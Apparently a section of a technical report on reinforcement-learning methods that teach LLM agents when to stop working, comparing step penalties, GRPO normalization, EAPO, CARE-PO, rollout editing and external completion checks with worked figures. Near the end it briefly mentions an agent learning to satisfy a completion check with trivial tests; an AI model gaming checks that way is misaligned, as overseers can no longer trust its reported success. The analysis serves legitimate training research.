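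## Changing the training so that agents learn when to stop

In the SymPy example, a pass/fail reward gives the quick fix and the checked fix the same advantage, and when every rollout in a group passes, the reward gives no training signal. Developers can try to correct this by penalizing extra work, changing how training assigns credit to actions taken after success, or giving the agent an explicit stopping rule. Any of these changes can teach the agent to quit too early if taken too far. Most of the experiments so far used mathematics or web research, so they are better evidence of how such changes can go wrong than of how much work a coding agent would save.

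### Charging for each step

The simplest penalty subtracts a small amount, λ, for every step. Suppose λ is 0.002 and the penalty applies only to runs that pass. The quick fix takes 11 steps and scores 0.978, the checked fix takes 51 and scores 0.898, and the two failures score 0. Their advantages become +1.08, +0.91, −1.00 and −1.00. The update still reinforces both successes, but it now reinforces submitting early slightly more.

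Penalizing steps in failed runs as well as successful ones can backfire. Suppose all four attempts at a hard task fail, two of them giving up after 10 steps and two searching for 50. Their rewards differ only by the penalty, so GRPO gives +1 to the runs that gave up and −1 to the runs that kept looking. The agent learns to abandon tasks that it might later have learned to solve. If the penalty applies only to successful runs, all four score 0 and the group has no effect on training.

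Every success must also score higher than every failure after the penalty is subtracted. At 0.05 per step, the checked fix would score −1.55, below the 0 for a failure. Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per tool call without this problem because a wrong answer scored −1 and a rollout had at most 16 rounds of calls. With one call per round, a correct answer scored at least 0.2.

### Why a tiny charge can have a large effect

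When every rollout in a group passes, GRPO pushes towards shorter runs as hard with a charge of 0.001 as with a charge of 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The same happened with the length penalty near the token limit. Suppose a final check adds a charge of 0.001 and raises the chance of passing from 95% to 97%, a gain worth twenty times the charge. If four of the eight rollouts in each group do the check, all eight pass in about 72% of groups, and in those groups each checked rollout gets an advantage of −1 and each unchecked one gets +1. Averaged over all groups, the total advantage of the four checked rollouts is about −2.8, so training removes the check even though the check increases the expected reward.

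Dr. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The same total is about +0.04, and the agent learns to keep the check. Anyone adding a penalty for work should therefore look at how the algorithm normalizes rewards before choosing the size of the penalty.

### Charging less on hard questions

Making the charge depend on difficulty is another way to protect useful work. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that strong penalties early in training may discourage a model from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. Their method, EAPO, multiplies each rollout's reward by

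d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

Here d is the share of the group's rollouts that fail, and "extra calls" is the number of tool calls beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. The setting β controls how strong the penalty is and was 1 in the main experiments. If 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, two extra calls multiply the reward by 0.24. If only 2 of 16 are correct, the same two calls multiply it by 0.89. At least two rollouts in each group have their tools disabled, which shows whether the model could have answered without them.

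Chen and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on nine sets of mathematics and search questions. Models trained with EAPO made 18–25% fewer tool calls than those trained with plain GRPO, and their average scores were 7–10% higher in relative terms (about 4 to 5 percentage points for the two Qwen models). For the 7B model, the whole reduction came from search questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. It already made only about one call per mathematics problem.

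EAPO also changes how much weight individual tokens get, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A second experiment comes closer by removing the reward adjustment. Without it, calls on one set of search questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and accuracy fell slightly, while calls on mathematics problems barely changed. A moderate β worked better than none, and a very large one lowered accuracy. These runs all used the difficulty adjustment, so they don't test the warning about strong early penalties.

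Under this formula, an extra tool call can reduce the punishment for bad formatting. A badly formatted response starts with a reward of −1, and an extra call can lower the multiplier, which makes the reward less negative. Developers who copy this design can avoid this problem by applying the multiplier only to positive rewards.

### When agents stop calling tools altogether

Ye and colleagues observed the kind of collapse that Chen and colleagues warn about. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with OTC-PO, an existing method that rewards correct rollouts for using few tool calls relative to the shortest correct rollout in the group. After 300 training steps, the 27B model made 0.01 calls per rollout. In a longer run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse.

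One likely reason is that the standard gets stricter as the model changes. As rollouts get shorter, the shortest correct one also gets shorter, and the next update compares every rollout with it. EAPO uses the same kind of moving standard, but its difficulty adjustment weakens the pressure toward shorter rollouts when many rollouts fail.

CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, sets the standard before training. A language model reads a successful run of each task and estimates how many calls the task really needs. This is the reference budget. The cost of a rollout is

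u = charged calls / reference budget + share of the required evidence never found

An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two charged calls. A correct answer then earns

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The setting γ controls how much each call lowers the reward. The table gives the reward for a correct answer when the budget is four calls and γ is 1.

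| Correct rollout | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, all evidence found | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 4 calls, all evidence found | 1 | 1.00 |
| No calls, no evidence found | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 calls, all evidence found | 2 | 0.62 |
| 12 calls, all evidence found | 3 | 0.52 |
| 20 calls, all evidence found | 5 | 0.50 |

A lucky guess without any calls scores no more than a correct answer that uses the whole budget. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for the evidence the agent found, but always less than 0.5. A wrong answer with no calls earns 0, so the agent has no incentive to give up.

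The penalty for each extra call also shrinks as tasks get harder. Near the budget, one more call adds about 0.125 to the penalty when the budget is four calls and 0.05 when it is ten. The penalty does little to stop a run that is already far over its budget, because it levels off, and going from 12 calls to 20 adds less than 0.02.

Ye and colleagues add the original successful run to each group so that some training signal remains when all the rollouts behave alike. If most of the model's own rollouts fail, that run scores above the average, and training makes the model more likely to act the same way. With this addition and the cost term, the 27B model settled at about three calls per rollout.

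One trained model offers two settings, because a tag in the prompt tells it whether calls are expensive or cheap, and the reward during training matched the tag. On GAIA, the results were:

| Model | Before training | "Low effort" tag | "High effort" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% correct, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2% correct, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
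| 27B | 51.3% correct, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

More than half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that used to hit the 20-call limit, most of which were failures. But the model also learned to do less on questions it could already answer. On the 37 questions it got right in every run both before and after training, it made 57.5% fewer calls.

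The same model cut too many calls on questions that needed only a couple of searches. On 2Wiki, one such benchmark, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The training tasks all came from runs with plenty of calls to remove, which may have taught the model to cut calls even when it needed them all.

### Paying for finished parts

If a task has several parts, the reward can compare how many the agent finishes with how many calls it makes. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of this idea on agents that answer multi-part questions with tools. "Recall" is the share of the parts that the agent solves. "Precision" is the number of solved parts divided by the number of calls. The third version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two and simplifies to

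F1 = 2 × parts solved / (parts required + calls made)

The researchers kept the starting model, data and algorithm the same and changed only the reward. When the reward was recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply and training also collapsed, but later. With F1, both the number of turns and the training remained stable.

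The precision result arises because an agent that solves one of four parts with a single call has a precision of 1, the same as an agent that solves all four with four calls. The first agent therefore has no reason to attempt the harder parts.

The recall result is more relevant to pass/fail rewards, because recall also doesn't penalize extra work. It shows that such a reward can make runs much longer in at least one set-up. But recall gives partial credit, so an agent that has solved three of the four parts still gains by trying for the fourth, whereas a pass/fail reward gives no credit until everything works. The turn counts also don't separate work on unsolved parts from work after the whole task was done.

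When F1 is the reward, an agent should stop unless the next call's chance of solving another part is more than half the current score. After solving three of four parts in three calls, the agent has an F1 of 0.86, so the next call needs a chance above 43% to raise the expected score. Once all four parts are solved, any further call lowers the score. This rule can also make an agent stop too soon. It would abandon a final part that each call has only a 30% chance of solving, even if that part matters most to the user.

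F1 prevented runaway growth but didn't shorten runs. The 32B agent took 3.1 steps per part both before and after reinforcement learning, while its score on the main benchmark rose from 52.1% to 64.3%.

### Editing the successful rollouts

A charge for steps applies to the search for a solution as well as to the work after it. Dynamic Rollout Editing, the method of Wei and colleagues, applies pressure only after the answer has appeared. Training proceeds as follows:

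1. The model produces four rollouts for a problem, and the software finds where the correct answer first appears in each.
2. Starting there, the software adds a "Final Answer" cue and lets the model finish. It moves on sentence by sentence until the model closes its reasoning with the correct answer. This avoids cutting a rollout in the middle of a calculation.
3. It keeps the reasoning up to that point, discards the rest, and has the model write a new final response. If that response is also correct, the edited rollout joins the group. Otherwise, an unedited copy does.
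4. An accepted edit scores 1, a correct original 0, and anything incorrect −1.

The scores rank a short success above a long one, and both above a failure. If every correct original has an accepted edit and the wrong ones have none, the advantages are:

| Correct originals out of 4 | Accepted edit | Correct original | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 2 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
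| 3 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |

Training therefore pushes the model harder to stop as it gets better at a problem. Even long successes get a positive advantage while the model rarely succeeds, but training strongly discourages the extra reasoning once the model always succeeds.

A negative advantage on a correct original could also discourage the reasoning that found the answer. To prevent this, the update leaves out the part that the original and its edit share. When the update included that part, the model's reasoning before the answer got shorter and its accuracy later fell.

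The method shortened the average reasoning of three Qwen3 models by 28%, 22% and 25%. Accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 point for the largest. Most of the reasoning it removed came after the correct answer had appeared. A conventional length penalty shortened reasoning by only 2–6% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

That comparison somewhat favours the editing method, because Wei and colleagues stopped its training once the model's reasoning was short enough but tested the length penalty after a fixed 100 steps. The savings were smaller on programming problems (8–17%), and the training used only mathematics.

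For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to cut a successful run at its first correct patch and add a submission. But the agent can't tell when its patch becomes correct. If correct and wrong first patches look the same to it, it might learn to submit after any first patch and fail tasks it would otherwise have solved. It would be safer to cut the run only after the agent has seen some evidence that the patch is correct, such as a second passing self-test on it. Agents could also respond by moving their extra checks before the fix, where this kind of cut wouldn't remove them.

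### Giving less credit to each confirmation

*Know When to Stop*, by Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), also works within the rollout, but it changes the credit instead of the text. It splits a response wherever the model commits to an answer, then gives positive credit to segments that end in a correct answer and negative credit to those that end in a wrong one. In the broken SymPy fix, the same approach would reward the correct edit at step 10 and penalize the tidying that ruined it.

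The model gets less credit each time it confirms a correct answer. With a decay factor of 0.5, it would get full credit for first reaching the answer, half for the first confirmation, a quarter for the second, and so on down to a minimum. The count resets if the model moves to a wrong answer, so it gets full credit for returning to the correct one.

This decay reduces the reward for rechecking but doesn't make stopping better than rechecking, because even the tenth confirmation gets a little positive credit. Consistent with this, responses were almost exactly as long as with Dr. GRPO, although average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was higher (59.5% compared with 58.1%). The model abandoned its approach 41% less often, so it seems to have used the same amount of text more productively. In a separate test with ordinary GRPO, removing the decay lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to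 56.8%. The decay may therefore help a model keep a correct answer, but there is little sign that it teaches the model to stop.

### A higher reward for not needing to check

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train an agent solely to judge whether another agent has completed a task on a computer, such as adding notes to every slide in a presentation. A "Judge" model takes the recorded screenshots and either gives a verdict or calls a "Probe" to inspect the computer.

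The reward depends on whether the verdict is right and on whether the Judge used the Probe:

- A correct verdict earns most if the Judge reached it without probing.
- A wrong verdict costs most if the Judge didn't probe.
- Failing to reach a verdict gets the lowest reward of all.

This order gives the Judge a confidence threshold for answering without probing, which a pass/fail reward does not. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 without probing and 0.8 with it, and a wrong verdict earns −1 without probing and −0.5 with it. If probing would make the Judge right 95% of the time, probing earns 0.735 on average, so the Judge should answer immediately only if it is more than about 87% sure. If probing would make it right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 77% because the check is less informative.

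The trained 4B Judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for the same model with only a prompt and 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with a few examples. It also used 48–60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4. In the slides task, GPT-5.4 generated a request to compare every slide and never reached a verdict, while the trained Judge searched for one slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

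These gains can't all come from the bonus for not probing, because training also taught the Judge what to look for. The bonus depends only on whether the Judge probes at all, so after the first inspection, a second carries no further penalty. This design therefore teaches an agent when to start checking better than it teaches when to finish.

### Prompting, asking and fine-tuning

Developers can also tell an agent when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to submit once the tests pass, which cut costs by 8.4%. They also tried asking agents whether they were ready to submit, but the agents said yes only 6–7% of the time. That reluctance is far out of proportion to the risk, since roughly 70% of patches were correct when a self-test had passed. It isn't irrational, however, for an agent that has never been penalized for running another check and isn't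 told the downside of waiting.

Fine-tuning worked better. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to follow the two-pass rule, it cut cost by 30% and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks, averaged over six random seeds. In their replication runs, imposing the same rule through software saved less, with a similar loss in tasks solved, possibly because a fine-tuned agent can also change what it does before the tests pass, while an imposed rule only ends the run sooner.

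Ye and colleagues also found that training a model to make fewer calls worked better than instructing it to. When the prompt stated a call budget, the untrained 9B model made slightly more calls than before (8.5 instead of 8.3), and its success rate fell by 4.8 points. Adding a "low effort" tag removed 1.25 calls from the untrained model and lowered its success rate by 3.2 points. After training, the tag removed 4.84 calls and lowered the success rate by only 0.4 points, because the model had learned which calls it could do without.

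### Completion checks outside the model

Software around the agent can take over part of the decision to stop by checking the log for evidence that the task has succeeded. It can guard against premature stopping by refusing a submission until the evidence appears, as the software in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* does, and against over-insurance by submitting as soon as the evidence appears.

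For the SymPy bug, the software could check for the signs of sensible stopping listed earlier, such as a test that fails on the original code and passes on the patched code. It could also search the patch for required function names, which the agents in *FeatureArc* often left out.

The external check is only as reliable as the evidence it accepts, and a passing self-test is often weak evidence. An agent trained with the check in place may also learn to satisfy it with trivial tests, as Farquhar and colleagues' model did. Developers can remove the direct incentive to do this by basing the reward only on the hidden tests and using the check only to control when the run ends.

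### Which change to try first

A developer should fix a weak grader before adding any penalty for the work an agent does. Such a grader barely rewards some useful checks, so even a small penalty could train the agent to skip them.

An external stopping rule is the natural next step because it needs no training, and the developer can test it on recorded runs and remove it if it does harm. If the rule works, fine-tuning the agent to follow it may save more. Both approaches depend on the agent running tests that the software can recognize, which Qwen3-Coder rarely did.

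Changing the reward makes the most sense for a team that is already running reinforcement learning. Penalizing successful runs slightly for their length requires only a step count. Editing rollouts targets the extra work more precisely, but for coding agents it requires running the hidden tests on many intermediate patches, and the evidence for it comes from reasoning models.

None of these changes reliably raises the solve rate. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that ranking successful runs against each other did not raise it. EAPO and CARE-PO improved accuracy, but EAPO also reweights tokens and CARE-PO also adds successful runs and partial credit, so the improvement may have little to do with the penalty for each call.

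### Choosing the size of the charge

The charge should reflect what a step costs compared with what a solved task is worth. Suppose each step costs $0.01 and a correct patch is worth $5. Then

λ = 0.01 / 5 = 0.002 per step

If the longest allowed run is 250 steps, the largest possible charge is 0.5, so a success always scores more than a failure.

We can see the effect of this charge in the earlier worked example, where each check adds less to the chance of passing than the one before. Suppose that each check takes eight steps, which costs $0.08, and that the agent learns the best policy for each charge and can do at most ten checks. The last column of the table is the expected value of the patch minus the cost of the checks.

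| Charge per step | Checks | Chance of passing | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98.0% | $4.10 |
| 0.0004 | 5 | 97.5% | $4.48 |
| 0.002 | 3 | 95.9% | $4.56 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 89.2% | $4.38 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 80.0% | $4.00 |

Copying the 0.05 from the mathematics experiments would be worse than having no charge. A charge five times smaller than the best value loses $0.08 per task, while one five times larger loses $0.18, so it is safer to start low, perhaps at 0.0005, and raise the charge in stages.

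For these numbers to be meaningful in training, the step penalty should apply only to successful runs, and the algorithm shouldn't divide by the group's standard deviation. After each increase in the penalty, the developer can compare the solve rate on a fixed set of tasks and count how many runs end without a relevant test after the final edit. If that count rises, or the solve rate drops by more than the saved steps justify, the penalty is too high, even if it is below 0.002.
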